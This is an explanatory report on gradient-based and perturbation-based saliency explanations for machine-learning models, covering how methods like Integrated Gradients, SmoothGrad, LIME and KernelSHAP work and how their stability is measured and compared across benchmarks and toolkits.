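# The Stability of Perturbation-Based and Gradient-Based Saliency Explanations, and What It Means for Trust

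## What are perturbation-based and gradient-based explanations?

A saliency explanation, also called a feature attribution, scores how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction by a machine-learning model. These parts, called features, may be pixels in a photograph, words in a review or fields in a loan application. People use these scores because many models, especially neural networks, are too large for anyone to follow their calculations.

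*A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) illustrates the scores with an invented loan refusal. They are −0.35 for the applicant's credit rating of 580, −0.25 for the annual income of $28,000, −0.15 for existing debt of $10,000, and +0.10 for length of employment. Negative scores count towards refusal, and the credit rating has the most negative one, so the bank tells the applicant that it mattered most.

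Two families of methods produce such scores. Perturbation-based methods change or remove parts of the input, run the model again and compute scores from its outputs. Gradient-based methods compute scores from the derivatives of the model's output, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls when a feature changes slightly. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) compares one method from each family on a photograph of a cat and a dog. For the label "tiger cat", the paper's gradient-based method highlighted the cat. Occlusion, a perturbation-based method that covers one patch of the picture at a time, gave a very similar map but took orders of magnitude more computation.

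The two families do not always agree so well. Either can also give different scores for two inputs that look the same, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) reported in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that perturbation-based explanations are more prone to this. They use "saliency" only for gradient-type methods, but from here on this report uses it for both families.

### Methods that read gradients

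The plain gradient comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Suppose an image classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for class $c$. If the score were linear, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ would show how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear approximation holds, and its weights are the derivatives:

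$$w_i = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_0}$$

The absolute value of $w_i$ is the pixel's saliency. A single backward pass through the network gives all of them at once.

A slope is a local thing, though, and a feature can matter a great deal where the slope is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a model with one input whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ (a black image, for instance) to the input:

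$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, users approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. They also have to choose the baseline, which affects the scores. For example, a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero however the model uses it.

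Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, had a different complaint, which was that plain gradient maps look speckled. They suspected that the derivative fluctuates over distances too small for the eye to notice, and so they averaged it over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

Here $M_c$ is the plain gradient map and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. In visual checks, the maps looked good with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and changed little beyond 50 copies.

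Grad-CAM works on regions, not single pixels. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, turns a picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps, $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM differentiates the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of the last convolutional layer's maps, averages the derivatives over the $Z$ cells of each map to get one weight per map, adds the maps up with those weights and discards negative values:

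$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is coarse, a 14-by-14 grid in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mention.

### Methods that change the input

Occlusion is the simplest of these. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A patch's score is how much that probability drops when the square covers it. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the model's top prediction became "tennis ball".

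Covering one patch at a time misses whatever depends on several patches together. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, varies many parts at once:

1. Split the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or, in an image, "superpixels" (patches of similar pixels).
2. Make thousands of variants, each with a random subset of pieces deleted or greyed out.
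3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, using $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ the "kernel width".
5. Fit a linear model with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients to the weighted outputs, and report the coefficients as the scores.

KernelSHAP looks much like this from outside, but it has a definite target, the Shapley value. Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a joint payoff among players. With features as the players and the model's output as the payoff, the recipe is to add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes as each arrives, and average over every possible order. For a set $F$ of features,

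$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present.

Two features are enough to see it work. Sundararajan and colleagues use a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers; imagine a lender who caps a loan at the lower of an income limit $x_1$ and a collateral limit $x_2$. Let $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, and let an absent feature count as 0. With no features, or only one, the output is 0. With both it is 1. If $x_1$ arrives first it adds 0 and $x_2$ then adds 1; in the other order $x_1$ gets the credit. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore ½. The other methods give different scores for this one prediction:

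| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise $\sigma = 2$, many copies | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Occlusion, replacing a feature with 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, absent features set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All of these scores are calculated correctly. Only the income limit is binding, so the gradient methods without noise give credit only to that feature. SmoothGrad gives $x_2$ some credit because $x_2$ is the smaller number in about 24% of the noisy copies. Occlusion gives each feature a score of 1 because removing either reduces the loan to zero, so its scores add up to twice the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that the preference between it and Shapley is "somewhat subjective".

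With $M$ features there are $2^M$ subsets, or coalitions, and running the model on all of them soon becomes impossible. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a weighted linear regression recovers the Shapley values, provided that a coalition of size $|z|$ gets the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

With the four features in the loan refusal, coalitions of one or three features get a weight of ¼, and coalitions of two get ⅛. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up exactly. KernelSHAP is this regression, run on a sample of coalitions when there are too many to list. LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb and do not in general produce Shapley values.

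Most models cannot run with a column missing, so a removed feature needs a replacement value. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish three kinds of replacement: a fixed baseline value, values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining features, and values drawn to fit the remaining features. The records that supply the values are the background data, and they directly affect the scores. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, its weight times its distance from the background average. Suppose each $1,000 of income adds 0.01 to a credit model's output. The income score for an applicant earning $28,000 is then −0.17 against a background that averages $45,000, and −0.32 against one that averages $60,000. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*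 (2026) compares each declined applicant with 50 reference applicants who passed (30 in one dataset). This comparison suits someone who wants to know what successful applicants had that they lacked, but, as the paper points out, scores that add up exactly do not prove that the reference group was the right one.

### What each family needs

Gradient-based methods need access to the model's internals, and the model must have useful derivatives. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, doesn't, because its output changes in steps and is flat in between. Grad-CAM also needs a convolutional layer. Perturbation-based methods only need to send inputs and read outputs, which is often all an outside auditor can do. But they need many queries, which can be slow. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop in under three seconds with 5,000 samples, but explaining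 one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

In their 2018 comparison, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested only LIME and SHAP on random forests, saying that their other methods require gradients or activations. Occlusion, one of those other methods, strictly requires neither.

The two families overlap. SmoothGrad perturbs the input and then computes gradients, and *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a perturbation-based method. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proved that a simplified LIME converges to the same scores as SmoothGrad when both use the same noise and many samples. This version of LIME is for continuous features and uses Gaussian noise, with no distance weights and no cap on the number of coefficients.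 In the lending example, it would also arrive at 0.76 and 0.24, without computing a derivative.

The distinction between the two families is similarly blurred on real credit data. *MOUNTAINEER* (2024) applied seven methods to one neural network trained on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, and compared the overall shape of the explanations across applicants. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input gave similar results, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad fell outside that group. A plausible reason is that these two measure a slope, while the other five give something closer to a contribution measured from a reference point.

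### Four things that can change

Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. At least four kinds of change fit this description, and a method can be stable under one but not another.

If an applicant's income changes slightly, from $28,000 to $28,100, and the prediction hardly changes, the explanation should hardly change either. This is input stability, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola called "robustness".

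Rerun stability is how little a method's explanation changes when the random seed changes but the model and input stay fixed. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are automatically stable in this sense because they involve no random draws. LIME, sampled KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad use random draws, so they are not guaranteed to be. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 records from four tabular datasets. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical every time, while LIME's rankings were less dependable on every record. Knowing that a method is perturbation-based therefore reveals little about its rerun stability.

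The method's settings may change, including the noise level, kernel width, number of samples, baseline and background data. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) held a random forest fixed, took the 150 training records nearest to each case, and shuffled the numerical columns, the categorical columns or all of them before fitting a local explanation. It then compared the resulting coefficients, but warned that such comparisons "measure sensitivity, not attribution correctness". Some changes in settings should alter the scores. Replacing all applicants with approved applicants as the background should do so because it changes what each case is compared with, while doubling the number of samples should not.

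Finally, the model may change through retraining. Training on the same data from a different random start can produce a network with equal accuracy but different saliency maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) treats this as well known and attributes it to data shuffling and initial weights. This is the hardest case to judge. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports the condition that retrained copies should share explanations when they follow the same reasoning path. But two copies may well make the same predictions for different reasons, and an unchanged explanation would then be suspect.

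The terminology is not standardized. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses "identity" to mean that identical inputs receive identical explanations, and "stability" to mean that similar inputs receive similar ones. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* uses "consistency" and "continuity" instead. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) also includes both of those terms in its scheme for sorting the metrics of 362 publications. For Lundberg and Lee, however, "consistency" means that a feature's score must not fall when the model changes to rely on it more.

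### Stability and faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. A program that printed −0.35, −0.25, −0.15 and +0.10 for every applicant would pass all four stability tests, but its output would be useless as an explanation because it wouldn't depend on the model.

The reverse also happens. When the lender's two limits change slightly, from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1), the loan stays at 1, but the plain gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both gradients are correct, because the binding limit has changed. The Shapley values stay at ½ each, so the score that perturbation methods estimate is steadier in this small case.

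Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation faithful. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) distinguish getting the sign of a feature's effect right from getting its size right. They argue that for differentiable classifiers on continuous data, any method that gets the signs right must agree in sign with the gradient. By that standard, a score of zero on the flat stretch of the one-input model is correct, because a small change in the input there doesn't change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues treat the same zero as the defect that Integrated Gradients was designed to fix. Stability tests can be run without settling this disagreement, which makes them easier to run but limits what they can show. Sengupta and colleagues present their reliability index as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it.

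If two runs of an explanation method on the same input give different results, and there is one right answer, then at least one run is wrong by half the distance between them or more. This doesn't hold for explanations of neighbouring inputs, because the right answer may also differ between those inputs. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* maintains that a method which gives different explanations for identical inputs cannot be accurate. That is too strong, since a Shapley estimate that varies only in the third decimal place is accurate enough for a loan officer to use.

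## How is the stability of an explanation measured?

Whether an explanation has changed much depends on what one compares: the scores, their order or the picture they make. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen measures, most of which fit into the same test of input stability:

1. Choose some inputs, usually a random sample of the test data.
2. Make slightly changed copies of each input.
3. Run the model on the copies and drop those that get a different prediction.
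4. Explain the original and the remaining copies, using the same method and settings.
5. Score the difference between each copy's explanation and the original's, and report the largest or the average.

For rerun stability, it is enough to run the method several times on one input and compare the results.

Small details of how the inputs are perturbed determine how hard a stability test is. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) sampled 100 test records from each of three tabular datasets and made 50 copies of each. They added a little random noise (a setting of 0.05) to the numerical features, and they describe replacing the values of yes-or-no features with random draws that are 1 only 3% of the time. Taken literally, this would turn almost every 1 into a 0. But their stated aim was to change only a few values, so they probably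 meant to flip about 3% of them.

### Keeping the prediction fixed

An explanation accounts for one prediction. If a model's output changes from approval to refusal when a loan application is slightly altered, the two explanations should differ because they account for different decisions. Counting that difference as instability would wrongly attribute a change in the model's output to the explanation method.

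Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, make this filter the centre of an image benchmark. For a set of images $D$, a classifier $f$ and a change $\tau$, such as a 15-degree rotation, they keep only the pairs

$$D_\tau = \{(x, \tau(x)) : \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(\tau(x)),\ x \in D\}$$

in which the top class stays the same. They also report the retention rate, $|D_\tau|/|D|$, next to every stability score. This is a good habit, because the rate can be tiny: in their worst conditions, 99% of the pairs had changed predictions. A stability score then describes the few images whose predictions survived, and these are probably images that the model classifies by a wide margin. Their own retention figures need care, though. Averaged by type of change they come to about 13%, and averaged by dataset to about 35%, although both averages should cover the same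 runs.

The filter is also coarse because it checks only the top class, so an image passes even if the model's confidence falls from 99% to 51%. A stricter rule would also limit the change in confidence. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention that option but leave open how it would affect the scores.

Published accounts differ on which methods filter. The formula that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used in 2018 has no such condition, although they wanted changes too subtle to affect the prediction much. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues add the condition when they restate that formula. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar list the toolkit OpenXAI among those that do not filter, but *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) includes the condition in all three of its stability formulas. Anyone comparing two published scores has to check first whether each was computed with the filter.

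### Searching for the worst change

The best-known measure is the local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Write $e(x)$ for the list of scores that a method gives to input $x$, and $\lVert v \rVert$ for the length of a list of numbers $v$ (the square root of the sum of their squares). The estimate is the largest ratio of change in explanation to change in input within a small neighbourhood $B_\epsilon(x_i)$:

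$$\hat{L}(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\lVert e(x_i) - e(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert}$$

Suppose three features have the scores (0.40, 0.38, 0.02), and an input change of length 0.1 changes them to (0.38, 0.40, 0.02). The scores have moved by $\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.028$, so the ratio of score change to input change is about 0.28.

The neighbour with the largest ratio is difficult to find because methods like LIME cannot in general be differentiated to guide the search, and every try requires a new explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimization, which chooses each try based on the earlier ones, and let every feature move by up to 0.1. They allowed 200 explanation calls for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Any maximum found this way is a lower bound on the true one, and a search with 40 calls will usually find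 a smaller maximum than one with 200. The difference in calls therefore made LIME and SHAP look more stable, if anything.

Random draws can inflate the local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input among nearby inputs. If two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.01, then two inputs 0.001 apart will show a ratio of about 10 from that noise alone. A search for the largest ratio tends to end at such pairs. For methods with random draws, the estimate therefore mixes input stability with rerun stability. Using the same random seed for both inputs, or averaging many runs before taking the difference, would partly separate the two.

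The alternative to searching is to sample changes at random. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also did this, adding random noise to a picture of a handwritten digit and computing the same ratio for three noisy versions. Sampling shows how ordinary noise, such as rounding in an income figure or grain in a photo, affects an explanation. It is a poor way to find the worst case, especially for images, where the input can change in thousands of directions and a few dozen samples will probably miss the worst of them. A sampled maximum also grows with the number of samples, so a maximum over 50 samples is not comparable with one over 10.

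Neither approach suits categorical data, since nobody can be slightly more married. For such cases, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each record only with real records from the test set $X$ that lie within distance $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde{L}_X(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in X,\ \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert e(x_i) - e(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert}$$

They applied it to about 600 records from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The calculation is trivial and every record is realistic, but the result depends on which people are in the test set and how the categories are coded. If a category is coded as 0 or 1, two records that differ in it are at least 1 apart, so a radius of 0.1 would exclude the pair. Two identical records are zero distance apart, which makes the ratio undefined.

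### Making the numbers comparable

Multiplying all the scores in the example by ten raises the ratio from 0.28 to 2.8 without changing the ranking or what a reader could learn from it. A method that reports points out of 100 would therefore look a hundred times less stable than the same method reporting fractions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the ratio unitless, say that no single value is ideal, and compare it across methods. That comparison is fair only if the methods' scores share a scale, which they do not by default. SHAP scores are in units of the model's output, while a plain gradient is in units of output per unit of input.

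A second difficulty is that the ratio can grow without limit. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so the network's output is made of flat pieces joined at creases. The gradient jumps at each crease. In the example of the lender with two limits, the plain gradient flips between (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1). It changes by 1.41 over a distance of 0.0141, so the ratio is 100. Starting from (1, 1.0001) instead gives a ratio of 10,000, and points closer to the crease give still larger ratios.

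Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoid this by dropping the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation anywhere within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\lVert y - x \rVert \le r} \lVert e(y) - e(x) \rVert$$

For the lender, max-sensitivity is 1.41 at any radius that reaches across the crease. It stays finite as long as the scores do, and one can estimate it by random sampling, which is its main advantage. It cannot exceed $r$ times the largest Lipschitz ratio within the same radius. It still depends on scale, so multiplying the scores by ten also multiplies max-sensitivity by ten.

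Agarwal and colleagues deal with scale by using percentages. Their relative input stability divides the percentage change in the explanation by the percentage change in the input:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The divisions inside the bars are done feature by feature, the maximum is taken over the copies that keep the same prediction, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every score by ten no longer changes the result. Despite the name, higher values mean less stability.

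Two companion measures have the same numerator. Relative representation stability divides it by the percentage change in the model's internal values, such as the outputs of a hidden layer. Relative output stability divides it by the change in the raw outputs that the model later turns into probabilities. The argument for them is that a model can process two similar inputs quite differently and still give them the same label. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network on a toy dataset of circles and made slightly altered copies of one point. All the copies kept the point's class, but the network's internal values for some of them were more like those of the other class. A faithful explanation should probably change for those copies, but a measure based only on the input would rate it as less stable.

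Percentages also exaggerate changes in small scores. Suppose that, in the running example, only the last score changes, from 0.02 to 0.04. The unscaled ratio is 0.2, which is lower than for the swap of the two leading features, as it should be. But the feature-by-feature percentage change is 100%, against 7.3% for the swap, so a small change in a trivial feature counts as about fourteen times worse than a change in the main reason. A score of exactly zero is worse, because the percentage is then undefined, and LIME deliberately sets all but a chosen number of coefficients to zero. Yes-or-no features with the value 0 cause the same problem in the denominator.

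Relative output stability has another weakness. When the lender's gradient flips, the output does not change, so the measure divides by $\epsilon_{\min}$, an arbitrary small constant that mostly determines the result.

The version in *OpenXAI* is better behaved. There, Agarwal and colleagues divide by the length of the whole list of scores:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert e(x) \rVert} \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

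The swap then counts as a change of 5.1% and the doubling of the last score as 3.6%, which is the sensible order. Both versions are called "relative input stability", and the text around the second still uses the phrase "percent change", so the difference between the formulas is easy to miss. The whole-list version also fits the theory better. *Rethinking Stability* offers a proof that relative input stability cannot exceed relative representation stability times a constant, and one step of the proof works for whole lists but not, in general, feature by feature.

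### Comparing rankings

Many people read an explanation as a ranking, and for them it makes sense to ignore the sizes of the scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares the positions $r_j$ and $r'_j$ of each of $d$ features in two rankings. When there are no ties,

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j (r_j - r'_j)^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With three features, swapping the top two or the bottom two gives 0.5, although few readers would care about a swap at the bottom.

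Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scored features that two explanations have in common. Several studies use the Jaccard version, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. If two top-three lists share two features, plain overlap is 2/3 and the Jaccard version is 2/4. The result can depend heavily on $k$. If two explanations have the same top two features in opposite order, top-1 overlap is 0 and top-2 overlap is 1.

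Rank-biased overlap removes the need to pick one $k$. It averages the overlap $A_\ell$ at every depth $\ell$, giving more weight to the top. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compute

$$\mathrm{RBO} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{d} w_\ell A_\ell$$

where $w_\ell = \frac{1}{d}\left(1 - \frac{1}{d}\right)^{\ell-1}$ for every depth except the last. The last depth takes whatever weight is left over, and its overlap is always 1 because both lists are then complete.

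With three features, swapping the top two gives 0.67 and swapping the bottom two gives 0.89, a distinction that Spearman's correlation misses.

The following table puts the two changes side by side, for an input change of 0.1.

| Measure | Top two scores swap | Last score doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Change in scores ÷ change in input | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| The same, with all scores multiplied by ten | 2.8 | 2.0 |
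| Percentage change, feature by feature | 7.3% | 100% |
| Percentage change, whole list | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.67 | 1 |

Which row to believe depends on the use. A bank that must name the main reason for a refusal should worry about the swap. An analyst who reads the scores as amounts can shrug at it, since two features that were nearly tied are still nearly tied. (In reruns of SHAP, Hwang and colleagues found that distance and rank measures disagree in just this way.)

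Ranking features also requires deciding whether to take the signs of their scores into account. In the loan refusal, the credit rating scored −0.35 and the length of employment +0.10. Hwang and colleagues rank features by absolute size, which puts the credit rating first, whereas ranking by the signed values would put length of employment first. However, ranking by absolute size can miss a reversal in an explanation's meaning. If the credit rating's score changed from −0.35 to +0.35, the ranking would stay the same.

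Conti and colleagues take near-ties into account when they measure rerun stability. From their repeated runs they estimate the distribution of each feature's scores, and compute how far the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features are apart:

$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}$$

The distance between two features' score distributions is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is "k-stable" if the distances among its top $k$ features all reach a chosen threshold. If the scores 0.40, 0.38 and 0.02 each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the first two are only 0.27 apart and their order means little, while both are more than 0.99 from the third. A report of this explanation should name the first two as the leading features without ranking them. The measure accounts only for noise, so a method without random draws separates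 every pair of unequal scores perfectly, even when the gap is too small to matter.

### Comparing pictures

A saliency map for a standard colour image can have 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). Ranking them all is a poor guide to what a viewer sees. Structural similarity, a measure that engineers developed for comparing images, slides a small window over two maps $A_1$ and $A_2$ and compares their local patterns:

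$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_1\mu_2 + c_1}{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + c_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{12} + c_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + c_2}$$

The first fraction compares brightness and the second compares pattern. Within each window, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average brightnesses, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the denominators away from zero. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use windows of 11 by 11 pixels, after rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1. They average the resulting score with the Jaccard overlap of the top 100 values and a rank correlation rescaled to the same range, and they also report the three scores separately. The separate scores matter more than the average, because a map can keep its overall shape while its brightest spots move.

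Besides added noise, their benchmark tests rotation, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, brightening and JPEG compression. These changes are realistic, but rotation and shifting cause a problem for every measure that compares maps pixel by pixel. If a dog moves 20 pixels to the right and the highlighted region moves with it, the explanation has changed as it should, but the two maps no longer line up. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar note this misalignment but compare the maps without correcting it. Testing whether the explanation followed the dog would require shifting the second map back before comparing.

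### What counts as a good score?

None of these numbers means much alone, and the rule for reading them differs between OpenXAI's public leaderboard and the paper behind it. The leaderboard reports the logarithm of the relative measures and describes values closer to zero as better, where zero corresponds to a ratio of 1. The paper treats lower values as better, so −1.20 is a better score than −0.21, and the leaderboard's rule would reverse that ranking. The paper's rule makes more sense for a measure of stability. For a linear model, the plain gradient is the same everywhere and completely correct, so its ratio is 0 and its logarithm is negative infinity, which the leaderboard's rule would treat as the worst possible score.

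One way to interpret the scores is to run the same test on random explanations. OpenXAI, Conti and colleagues, and Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues all include this control. On OpenXAI's synthetic data with a simple model, for instance, LIME's log score for relative output stability was 12.17, which is close to no stability at all, since random scores got 12.34. The control has to draw new random scores for every copy, because reusing the same ones would make the explanation perfectly stable.

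Rank measures also need a reference level, since unrelated rankings partly agree by chance. Two random rankings of 8 features share an average of 1.1 of their top three features, while two random rankings of 60 features share 0.15. Sharing one of the top three is therefore weak agreement with 8 features but fairly strong agreement with 60. A rescaled rank correlation is 0.5 for unrelated maps, so the combined score of Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar does not fall to zero for them either.

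Pure chance is a very low bar, though, and any working method should clear it. Hwang and colleagues use null models, which are random processes with some realistic structure built in. For rankings, they start from one shared order and shuffle it to a varying degree, following what statisticians call a Mallows model. For scores, a Dirichlet distribution splits a fixed total $T$ at random among $d$ features, of which $r$ dominant ones get a share $\rho$ on average. The reference distance is the root of the average squared distance between two such random explanations:

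$$T\sqrt{\frac{2(1 - C)}{1 + \kappa}}, \qquad C = \frac{(1-\rho)^2}{d-r} + \frac{\rho^2}{r}$$

Here $C$ is larger when a few features hold most of the total, and a larger $\kappa$ means less variation. Hwang and colleagues set $T$ to 0.4. With ten features, two of which get 80% of the total, and $\kappa = 5$, $C$ is 0.325 and the reference distance is about 0.19. The swap in the running example moves the scores by 0.028, so by this standard it is negligible even though it changes the leading feature. The cutoff depends on the choice of $T$, $\rho$ and $\kappa$, and Hwang and colleagues do not adjust $T$ to the scores in each case. They present the cutoffs as practical guides, and exceeding one is not by itself evidence of harm.

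A reference level guards against reading too much into a mediocre score. It offers no protection at the other end of the scale, against a program that prints the same scores for everyone. By max-sensitivity, as Yeh and colleagues point out, such a constant explanation is the best possible. They pair the measure with one of faithfulness, called infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(I^\top e(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\right]$$

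Here $I$ is a random and fairly large change to the input. The first term is the change in output that the scores predict, and the second is the actual change in the model's output. For a linear model, the list of weights is the same for every input and has zero infidelity, so being constant is not a flaw. For most other models, a constant list predicts the wrong output changes for many inputs, which raises its infidelity.

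Tan argues in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* that an explanation should change wherever the prediction does. The procedure hides random parts of an image 5,000 times and records how much the model's confidence changes and how similar the explanation stays. Tan uses these records to calculate how strongly each part of the image affects the prediction and the explanation, then correlates the two sets of results. An explanation that never changes has no pattern of sensitivity to match the model's. Because the procedure requires 5,000 new explanations per image, Tan left out LIME and other perturbation-based methods, so the measure has so far compared gradient-type methods only with one another.

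### The toolkits

Three toolkits now provide ready-made code for most of these measurements. OpenXAI covers tabular data, with one synthetic dataset and seven real ones on subjects such as credit, income and health. It includes six explanation methods and the random control. It measures stability with the three relative measures in their whole-list form. For each test record, it takes the largest value among the copies, then averages these values over 1,000 records.

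Quantus is a more general library for neural networks, with more than 35 metrics. It classes eight of them as "robustness" metrics: the local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and its average-case version, the three relative measures, "continuity" (the strongest variation in explanation between an input and a changed copy) and "consistency". Consistency is a different kind of test, which measures how often inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, the developers added a check for changed predictions to the robustness metrics in version 0.3.1 and the relative measures in 0.3.2. The current version, 0.6.0, mainly speeds up faithfulness metrics.

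Quantus leaves many choices to its users. Its introductory example computes max-sensitivity from ten randomly perturbed copies of each image, using absolute, normalised scores. Normalising solves the scale problem, but ten copies are few for finding the worst case when an image has hundreds of pixels. According to the documentation, the metrics' original creators have not verified the code, so two papers that both report "max-sensitivity" may not have computed the same thing.

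*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark with a public dataset of about 326,000 saliency maps and 378,000 scores. It applies 17 explanation methods to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, and evaluates them with 20 metrics. Six of the metrics measure stability: the local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity, continuity and the three relative measures. Klein and colleagues say that the raw scores have "no semantic meaning" and can be extremely skewed. They therefore take the median score for each combination of dataset and model, average these medians, and rank the methods on each metric. They then report each method's average rank and the spread of its ranks.

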